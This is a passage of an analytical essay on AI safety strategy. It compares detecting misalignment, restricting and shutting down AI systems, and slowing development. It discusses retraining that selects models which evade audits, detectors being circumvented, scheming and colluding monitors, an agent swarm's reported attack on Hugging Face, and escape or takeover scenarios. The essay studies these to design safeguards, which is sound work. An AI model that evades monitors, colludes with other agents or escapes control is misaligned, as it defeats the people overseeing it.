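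Amodei's change of mind is a small test of this premise. He was persuaded to call for a slower pace by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and by AI's growing ability to build its successors. The attack helped change the view of someone with the power to act, but this evidence came from what the agents did in the outside world, not from a scan of their internal activity, and it arrived only after they had broken in. One executive's change of mind is also weak evidence of how companies and governments usually respond to warnings.

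Evidence can also weaken the will to act. If audits keep finding nothing, people will be less inclined to pay for precautions, even if the audits are poor.

Bowman argues that too much suspicion is harmful even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe. If early AGI systems are aligned and people are slow to trust them, the world loses safety research it needs before more powerful systems arrive. Cancelling all 100 deployments in the earlier example was wasteful for the same reason.

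But a targeted repair is cheap only when the fault has a cause that researchers can find and remove, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data. Bowman accepts that aligning a human-level model may be enormously slow and expensive, and that each new attempt may mean throwing away much of a costly training run. The plan then works only if competitors and regulators leave the developer enough time, and if the developer is able and willing to discard its own product.

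### Retraining until the model passes

The best-known objection to the plan is that repeated attempts may select for a model that can pass the tests while remaining misaligned. Bowman raises it too. Each time a developer catches a fault, changes the training and tries again, this adds a little selection pressure toward models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned.

Some invented figures show when this matters. Let a be the chance that a training attempt produces an aligned model, which always passes, and let m be the share of misaligned models that the checks miss. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

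(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model (a) | Misaligned models missed (m) | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99 | 1% |

Suppose checks catch 99% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts to build an aligned model succeed, a model that passes is about 99% likely to be aligned, but this falls to about 50% if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, but a long run of failures still suggests that a, the share of attempts that succeed, is low. With m, the share of misaligned models the checks miss, at 1%, ten failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times if a were 50%, and about 82% of the time if a were 1%.

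The table also assumes that m stays the same, but the changes a developer makes after each failure could teach models to evade the checks. If m started at 1% and doubled with each of five retries, it would reach 32%. Even with a at 50%, a model that passed at that point would have a 24% chance of being misaligned.

Bowman replies that the damage depends on how good and how varied the checks are. A developer with excellent versions of all the proposed methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening them, but one with only two or three methods and some bad luck could fail after a handful of rounds. Bowman admits that these estimates are uncertain, partly because they depend on how common one thinks misalignment is. The more rounds a developer needs, the more it should want new checks to add near the end, since earlier rounds can't have weakened them. Researchers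 should also look for the cause of a fault and not just train away its first symptom.

How a developer uses a detector matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) gives the example of researchers who find the internal pattern for "cat" and penalise a model during training whenever the pattern appears. The model can store the idea somewhere else and go on thinking about cats. Such a penalty puts pressure on the model to evade the detector throughout training, whereas Bowman's loop applies that pressure only when the developer starts again. A company that trained directly on its audit results would lose most of the loop's advantage.

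Critics of Barak's "four fake graphs" post doubt that companies will be so careful. One predicted that developers would keep training against whatever misalignment they could observe until their models looked aligned, whether or not they were. A company whose valuable model has failed an audit is under great pressure to make it usable again, even if nobody is sure that the underlying problem is gone. Bowman's reply covers a developer that looks for causes and keeps some checks in reserve, but it doesn't give a hurried developer any reason to do so.

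### Ambiguous findings

A warning sign may prove little. There is no sharp line between a model's mistakes and deliberate bad behaviour, and researchers lose some information when they translate internal activity into a concept such as "goal". Bowman proposes that developers should react if well-informed experts come to think that the model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. This threshold is sensible because it doesn't require proof. But Bowman adds that the judgement must account for competition, and that a developer should investigate more deeply when it has some assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. The same finding could therefore lead to less action when competition is fiercer, which is also when mistakes are more likely.

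A test that finds no misalignment is harder to interpret than one that does. Barak reported in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. One critic objected that this confuses detected misalignment with actual misalignment. A positive flu test is good evidence of flu, but a negative one doesn't show that the patient is healthy. The critic also gave the example of people in the 1600s trying to weigh a single atom of iron, whose scales would have read zero regardless of the atom's weight.

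Barak replied that monitoring and evaluations miss things but are not useless, so there is a limit to how far a model's actual alignment can differ from its observed alignment. He added that people's experience of using the models matched the test results. The critic answered that people can miss misalignment in everyday use as easily as in tests.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether models scheme. A model that merely cuts corners still follows its instructions to some extent, so a second model can usefully check its work. A schemer assigned to monitor another model could ignore its instructions and collude with that model. In March, Barak considered the lack of significant scheming or collusion perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far, and warned that if this changed, even measuring alignment would become hard. Four months later, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm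 of agents acted as what Amodei describes as a "fanatically devoted collective". The agents colluded with each other rather than with their monitors, but the attack still makes Barak's premise less secure.

Another commenter suggested monitoring the conditions for scheming instead of waiting for scheming to appear. On this view, a model schemes only if it resists correction, has misaligned goals, can get around its safeguards and understands its own situation. If three of these were rising, a low rate of scheming would not be very reassuring, because the lack of the fourth might be all that was preventing it. Barak wasn't sure that scheming can be divided into these parts, but the proposal would give researchers something to measure before a model starts scheming.

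### The capability ceiling

Bowman doesn't claim the plan will work for every future system. Once models reason much better than people, existing training methods may stop producing aligned ones, and the loop may never end. If it does end, the result will be weaker evidence that the model is aligned, because a model far better than people at thinking about AI safety might find ways round the checks that no human red team would have tried. Bowman expects capability tests, red-team exercises and warning signs from earlier models to show roughly when this point is near. By then, trustworthy early AGI systems should be able to do much of the necessary safety research at the level of human experts.

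Barak, who shares Bowman's priority, doesn't believe in this handover. Barak expects progress to be uneven and companies to deploy systems as they improve, so there will be no gap between the first AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful AI. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, society will already depend on AI in places where it could do great harm. Barak also expects safety to require years of work on data, testing and monitoring, rather than a single brilliant idea that an AI could supply.

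There may also be little time to carry out the plan. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. One of Barak's critics asked who would check the results once a company had 100,000 AI researchers working at superhuman speed. Barak agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning such large groups. Barak thought that making each agent and monitor trustworthy would help somewhat, but that developers would also need methods for studying more than how a single model responds to a single prompt.

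## The case for protecting the ability to intervene first

Companies may soon run thousands of expert-level agents before anyone knows how to check them as a group. Some writers conclude, for four reasons, that people should first secure the means to confine AI systems or shut them down. Few people are planning for an AI that has already escaped control. Developers can limit what a system can do before they understand its motives. The ability to intervene is hard to regain once lost. And people have no way to halt AI development itself, if they ever want to.

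### Few plans for an AI out of control

Gruetzemacher argues that almost all AI safety research is about preventing loss of control, and very little is about what to do afterwards. Somani, Friedman and colleagues had found similar gaps ten months earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study from the research organisation RAND. They found that the AI industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also wrote that ordinary security tools such as firewalls might not contain a rogue system, and that containment might fail altogether if the system gained significant resources before anyone noticed.

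Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and to protect employees who raise concerns. But they also call for agreed criteria for recognising a loss of control and for more reliable tests, so their study supports spending on response without ranking it above detection.

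Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to two kinds of incident. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental one, people lose control even though no system intends to take it, for instance because many agents react to one another too fast for anyone to step in.

Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker should also fail safe, so that a fault in it disconnects the AI instead of leaving it running. Against an adversary, officials would take stronger and stronger steps, and keep each one in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. Three classes of response run from local measures to national emergencies:

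| Class of response | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches, required human approval |
| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Shutdown of computing clusters and parts of networks | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2: shuts down infrastructure widely | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

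As a rule of thumb, Gruetzemacher would use a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would do. Class 2 could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so it would require extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. Automatic triggers are mostly unsuitable for it because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

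The easier responses are available only early on. A system that has just escaped may still depend on computers that people can identify, but it becomes much harder to stop once it has spread. Without heavy regulation, only the developer could probably end an adversarial incident while it is still in Class 0. Gruetzemacher therefore wants every leading developer to have its own reporting rules and internal circuit breakers. These could be in place soon with little political difficulty, whereas responses to higher-class incidents need governments to settle who may authorise what. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats the problem as institutional, because somebody has to decide that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

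Response already gets attention in some places. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 define four levels of severity and cover everything from prevention to recovery, although China's rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. In the United States, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that RAND has run a simulated meeting of the president's top security officials four times to practise responding to a "robot insurgency". OpenAI gained practical experience of response when it halted its models in July 2026.

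The neglect of measures to limit the losses from an AI emergency doesn't prove that more work on them would be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues would rather prevent an emergency than limit the losses from one. The neglect argument is strongest for early measures that take few resources, since a developer can adopt them without giving up any work on prevention.

### Limits that don't depend on motives

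Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote the full report behind Apollo Research's advice to limit a model's deployment context, tools and permissions. They would ideally base limits on what a model can do and tends to do, but researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. Researchers even disagree about whether a model would have to be able to copy itself. Several modest abilities might also be dangerous in combination, and developers usually set thresholds for one ability at a time. A government that waited for answers would have nothing to act on, so Stix and colleagues start with three things that people outside the model decide:

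- **Deployment context** is the setting together with the task. An AI that transcribes old military documents and one that helps to select targets both work for the military, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues also count critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.
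- **Affordances** are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to open cloud accounts. Developers should ask whether the task requires each one, and what else the system could do with it.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with those means. An agent might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them.

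Suppose a company uses an agent to sort customer emails. The agent has to read incoming mail, but it doesn't have to send any. By withholding permission to send, the company can prevent the agent from emailing customer records to an outsider without knowing whether the agent is misaligned, has misunderstood its instructions or has been tricked by a customer's message. Stix and colleagues stress that harmful malfunctions could occur even if researchers solved alignment. A search for bad motives would find nothing in an aligned system that malfunctions, but a limit on its permissions would still work.

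They also reviewed published accounts of how people might lose control of AI, and found 12 that were concrete enough to compare. In eight of them, people could eventually contain the damage, though perhaps with heavy losses. In the other four, the harm was permanent, as in human extinction. If most losses of control would be containable, the ability to contain them is very valuable. But the count reflects what writers have imagined in detail, so it is weak evidence of which outcomes are likely.

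According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, an AI turns against people when its best option for doing so looks better to it than its best option for cooperating. Developers can therefore make an AI with bad aims safer without changing those aims, either by limiting it so that the harmful option is less likely to succeed or by making cooperation more attractive.

Carlsmith compares oversight to prison guards and fixed restrictions to the bars of a cell. Guards can't watch everything, and they may respond too late. If reviewers check a random 10% of an AI's actions and the AI needs only three bad actions to succeed, there is a 73% chance that the reviewers check none of the three. A fixed restriction, such as a missing permission, applies to every action, including those nobody reviews.

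But monitoring has an advantage too, because monitors only have to recognise a harmful plan while it is under way, whereas people who design restrictions have to anticipate every plan. Restrictions are therefore most dependable when a system has few possible routes to harm. An agent that sorts email has few, but one that writes and runs software throughout a company has many more.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits to loosen over time, because restrictions make AI less useful and companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to remove them. This would eventually produce what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Apollo Research advises avoiding or delaying that state where possible, and preparing emergency plans, monitoring and other safeguards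 in case it arrives.

### Why lost capacity is hard to regain

A developer can suddenly lose the ability to stop an AI, because it can't recall weights that somebody has copied. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, compares an AI that runs in many places to a computer virus, because it has no central switch and might be extremely difficult to eradicate. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make a similar point in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. They write that shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres is fairly simple technically, but that it may not be feasible once the AI has spread across personal computers.

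People can also lose the ability to intervene more slowly, by coming to depend on AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment at which people lose the ability to shape their own future, since each step could feel like a convenience. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme case "slow capture," in which, over several years, people lose the skills to do without AI and the institutions that oversee it weaken.

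Dependence on AI also raises the amount of evidence that detection must provide to justify a shutdown. Suppose an AI failure would do $100 billion of damage and a timely shutdown would prevent all of it. If the shutdown costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. If dependence raises the cost to $30 billion, the chance has to be above 30%.

Detection seems easier to postpone than protecting the ability to intervene. Carlsmith suggests that developers could save copies of today's models and examine their motives later with better tools. This would come too late to prevent harm a model had already done, but developers could still learn what its motives were.

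Together these points make an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. With no standing restrictions, the earlier formula gives the chance of averting harm as d times r. Suppose d starts at 0.5 and r at 0.9, and there is enough money for one project a year. Detection work raises d to 0.9 in whichever year it happens. Intervention work keeps r at 0.9, but if nobody does it in the first year, copied weights and growing dependence permanently lower r to 0.6 by the end of that year.

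| Order of spending | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, then intervention | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.89 |
| Intervention, then detection | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.07 |

Putting intervention first averts less harm in the first year than putting detection first, but more in every later year. If the number of dangerous attempts is the same each year, it has averted more harm in total by the end of the third year. More generally, it averts more in total if the attempts after the first year outnumber those in the first year by more than a third. Detection should therefore come first for someone who expects most of the danger within a year, and intervention for someone who expects the danger to grow.

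This result assumes that detection can be improved just as much a year later. If models meanwhile learned to recognise tests, or stopped writing out their reasoning readably, the delayed work might raise d only to 0.6. Putting intervention first would then give 0.45, 0.54 and 0.54, and would never catch up with putting detection first. The option-value argument therefore holds only if intervention capacity decays faster than the capacity to detect, and nobody has measured either rate.

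The case for protecting the ability to intervene first is stronger for some measures than for others. Weight security and limits on dependence on AI have high option value because a failure in either may be permanent. Writing a shutdown plan has less, because a company that puts it off can usually still do it next year.

### An off switch for AI development

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the same reasoning to AI development as a whole. They distinguish an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The Halt would be a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers knew how to proceed safely.

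Barnett and Scher believe that a Halt will be necessary, but since there isn't enough political support for one, they mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt". They argue that people who disagree about the danger of misaligned AI could still agree to build the ability to halt. A government that worries mostly about terrorists, for example, might want the same power to find and stop a dangerous project.

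The switch would work mainly through computer chips. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a limited number of very advanced factories. Inspectors can count chips, check what they are doing and turn them off. Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could help to halt AI development and grade how ready the technology for each one is:

| Readiness | Number of measures | Examples |
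|---|---|---|
| High: no technological obstacle | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres |
| Medium: needs significant work | 12 | Weight security, gathering chips into registered data centres |
| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use |

These grades are preliminary estimates from July 2025 and cover only technology. Inspecting a data centre is technically easy, but a government may not let foreign inspectors in.

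Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, all of which need substantial control over chips. One, called "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that world leaders will act only after AI has done serious harm. It starts with an emergency shutdown, followed by worldwide monitoring of chips. Another would stop production of new AI chips. Rival countries could easily verify that production had stopped because the factories are so large and expensive.

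Most of the plans rely on technology that is still far from ready, so a government that waited for an emergency before developing it might be unable to halt AI. Barnett and colleagues want international chip tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder. Better algorithms could also weaken the ability to halt AI by letting developers do more with chips that nobody monitors. Some of the plans therefore restrict research as well as computing. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out an example treaty, also restricts both.

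### A switch nobody has reason to press

Critics can reply that a stop button is useless until someone has a reason to press it. In the formula, a slight improvement in response is worth (1 − s)d, which is zero if nobody detects anything. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who say we could just switch a dangerous AI off assume that they will identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard.

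This objection does not apply to standing restrictions, which need no alarm. It applies only partly to circuit breakers, which need a measurement but no diagnosis. A stock exchange, for example, halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, before anyone knows why. A company could likewise pause any agent that exceeded a set rate of actions. Gruetzemacher adds that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than milder ones, and that response should still work when detection is poor.

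These replies are weakest against a system that behaves well until it is hard to remove. Such a system would not trip a circuit breaker, and by the time the harm was obvious, the less disruptive responses would no longer be enough. Officials would have only the drastic ones left, which require the most certainty. The objection is therefore much more serious for a plan to shut down national infrastructure than for a limit on what an agent may do.

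A switch can be worth building even if people would press it only some of the times it was needed. Suppose one costs $20 billion, and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage unless someone pressed it. If people were certain to press it when needed, it would prevent $100 billion of expected damage, so a 20% chance of their pressing it would be enough for it to pay for itself. After it was built, each further 10-percentage-point increase in that chance would be worth another $10 billion, but the increase would have to come from better detection or greater willingness to act.

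### Strategies nobody foresaw

A system far more intelligent than people might find a way round any restriction. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty with limiting an AI's options, because people can't block a strategy they couldn't have imagined or interrupt one they don't recognise as harmful.

Carlsmith's main reply is to use restrictions on earlier, weaker systems. With good safeguards, some AI systems may be too weak to overpower humanity but still able to speed up safety research enormously. Restrictions could let people use these systems even if their motives were uncertain. Imperfect restrictions can also help, since a lower chance of success makes rebellion less attractive even to a very capable system.

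Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about superintelligent systems and would protect important infrastructure with physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass. A hostile AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it, and might not try if it expected to fail.

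But these protections would have to cover every route to an unrecoverable loss of control, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could manage such a large project. People would also remain a weak point. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that much more advanced systems could talk people into granting them wider permissions.

Carlsmith concludes that heavy reliance on restrictions should be temporary, because developers will probably need a mature science of shaping AI systems' goals by the time anyone builds a superintelligent one. Bowman describes a similar limit to the Bumpers plan, so the prospect of superintelligence doesn't favour either priority. But it does mean people have to use some of the time that restrictions give them to learn how models work.

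### Abuse of emergency powers

A government that could halt AI projects anywhere might use that power against its rivals or critics. Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends, and reply that careful design and joint enforcement by several countries can reduce the risk. They rate their preferred scenario as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" risk for a lasting bad regime. They give today's light regulation the same "mid" rating, so by their own estimate the switch doesn't reduce this danger.

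Some of the 35 measures that Barnett and colleagues list would be intrusive, such as tracking where leading AI researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring their computers. They acknowledge that halting AI would greatly expand international authority over its development. But they argue that governments would need much more invasive measures to control dangerous AI after its release, if they could control it at all, so limited oversight now might mean less intrusion overall. This argument holds only if the early powers stay limited. As a safeguard after an emergency, Gruetzemacher suggests counting a recovery as inadequate if it leaves power more concentrated.

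The seriousness of the objection depends on who controls the off switch. A company that authorises its security staff to stop its own models gains no power over anyone else. A national regulator that can order a company to stop does gain power over others, though courts and legislatures may be able to check it. An international body with the power to close data centres would need checks that don't yet exist, and designing them is as much a part of building an off switch as tracking the chips is.

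## The case for slowing development until both are ready

An off switch for AI development would also let people slow it down. Many employees of the leading AI companies want that option because they fear models will soon improve faster than anyone can learn to check or control them. If they are right, safety researchers lack time more than money, and choosing whether to fund detection or intervention first won't give them more time.

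An example with invented figures shows how much the pace of development could matter. Suppose developers detect 70% of dangerous attempts in time and can stop 70% of those, which averts 49% of the harm. Each new generation of models lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. A year of safety research adds 20 points, which developers can put into one rate or split between the two.

| Use of the year's research | Harm averted after two new generations | Harm averted after one |
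|---|---|---|
| All on detection | 35% | 48% |
| All on response | 35% | 48% |
| Half on each | 36% | 49% |

Halving the pace of AI development averts 13 percentage points more of the harm, while choosing the best use of the research over the worst averts only one point more. The choice of research matters more when one ability lags behind the other. If developers start at 90% for detection and 50% for response, and two generations of AI arrive, they avert 35% of the harm after a year's research on response, compared with 27% after a year's research on detection. The example also assumes that safety research goes just as fast when AI progress slows, which is doubtful if AI systems do much of that research.

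### What the proposals ask for

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now or name an event that should trigger one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. A signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

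Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke more bluntly about the danger but proposed no limit. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who stayed, agreed that they earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he later said he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that improve themselves. His admission that there is no plan is stronger evidence for slowing down than the 10% figure,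 which is a personal guess, because he leads the work and would know whether a plan exists.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

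Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's November essay calls for the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, and for companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. Anthropic already has a 14-day version that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The proposed wait is a standing restriction on every model that advances the frontier. Even if AI cut the time needed to build a successor to almost nothing, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei doesn't ask for a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build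 powerful AI first.

### A limit tied to prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different trigger in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of data, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it predicts data it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

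log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A score of L means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−L (strictly, the geometric mean). The scores below come from OpenAI's own code, and the percentages assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
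| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful written reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, along with models that are harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, probably faster than monitoring can improve. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

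Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. But his proposal gives detection a special role, because the condition for lifting the limit is better understanding and monitoring. Better weight security or a faster shutdown would not lift it.

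Perplexity would be a poor trigger by itself. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although OpenAI's models had become far more capable. Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for one of its models only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divided text into tokens the same way. Pachocki acknowledges both problems.

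### Why one company cannot buy enough time

A company that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals, unless it is willing to fall behind. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. One company could therefore gain a few months by slowing down alone. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain perhaps a year, which is the low end of what Amodei wants.

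People often compare this race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the incentives may be less destructive. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

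On a scale where extinction is worth 0 to a country and a future it leads is worth 1, the future after both countries hold back is worth m. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9m, so holding back is better when m is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, rushing may still be better. Each country would then do what it expected the other to do, and a credible promise to hold back could change the outcome.

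The example fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will rush whatever the other does. Detection could then help a slowdown by producing evidence that changes that side's mind.

### Layers that fail in different conditions

Others avoid ranking safeguards by using many at once, so that one can work when another fails. The details of Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques suggest which combinations might work. Drawing on published research, they judged whether each of seven conditions could defeat each of the seven techniques. The conditions were:

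- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay for the technique, in money or lost performance.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- **Spreading misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
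- **Hard checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Poor carry-over:** good behaviour learned in training doesn't extend to new situations.

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Capability, early deception, spreading misalignment, hard checking, poor carry-over |
| Training on AI ratings | The same five, and collusion |
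| Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate between two AIs before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spreading misalignment, hard checking, poor carry-over; cost unclear |
| Changing internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Early deception, poor carry-over |
| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, capability; collusion unclear |
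| Building up a stronger AI from tasks that a person has split into easier parts | Cost, early deception, collusion, poor carry-over |

The first three techniques are cheap but share almost all of their weaknesses, largely because they all rely on the way companies already train models. Debate and changes to internal patterns complement each other much better, since poor generalization is the only condition that clearly makes both fail. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on adding debate to ordinary training, though nobody yet knows whether it works in practice. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI because a company that adopted it would probably fall behind its competitors.

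This analysis also supports slowing down. Extreme or sudden gains in capability could cause five of the seven techniques to fail, so steadier progress would help all five. Dung and Mai say that political means of influencing AI development could be "enormously valuable" for this reason. A slowdown that bound every company could also make the expensive techniques easier to adopt, because a company using them would lose less ground to its rivals.

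The table doesn't include monitoring or restrictions, so it can't show whether detection and intervention can each work when the other fails. Dung and Mai expect evaluations, monitoring and governance controls to be useful layers of protection, though, because they work so differently from training.

### Slowing down also needs detection and intervention

A slowdown works only if someone can tell when a company breaks the rules and someone has the power to stop it. People planning a slowdown would therefore have to decide which of these abilities to build first, just as safety researchers do with AI models.

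Checking a company's conduct should be easier than checking a model's motives. An evaluator with access to the company's records could see whether it used a new model for research during the waiting period, without having to determine the model's motives. Amodei considers such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But according to Mowshowitz, companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

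Enforcement is harder, and Amodei accepts that some agreements between companies would need government support to be legal. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes agreement so difficult when Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more hopeful about it than about international agreements, because governments exist partly to solve such problems.

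These replies make a slowdown more plausible, but safety researchers would still have to choose which to put first. The signatories of the July letter want the ability to intervene to be in place before anyone has agreed when to use it. Barnett and Scher make the same argument for an off switch. Pachocki's plan needs a way to enforce the limit, as well as better detection before the limit can be lifted.

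Extra time also helps only if it is used well. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a superintelligent system that improves itself. If he is right, waiting for both to be ready would mean waiting forever. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Carlsmith responds to such pessimism by arguing that even a limited or temporary slowdown can make a significant difference, and that technical safety work is worth doing even if alignment proves hard.

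### Companies that call for pacing and keep training

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it told investors in its stock-market filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz reports. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, and his company xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worries Hubinger, because a model can help build its successor without being released.

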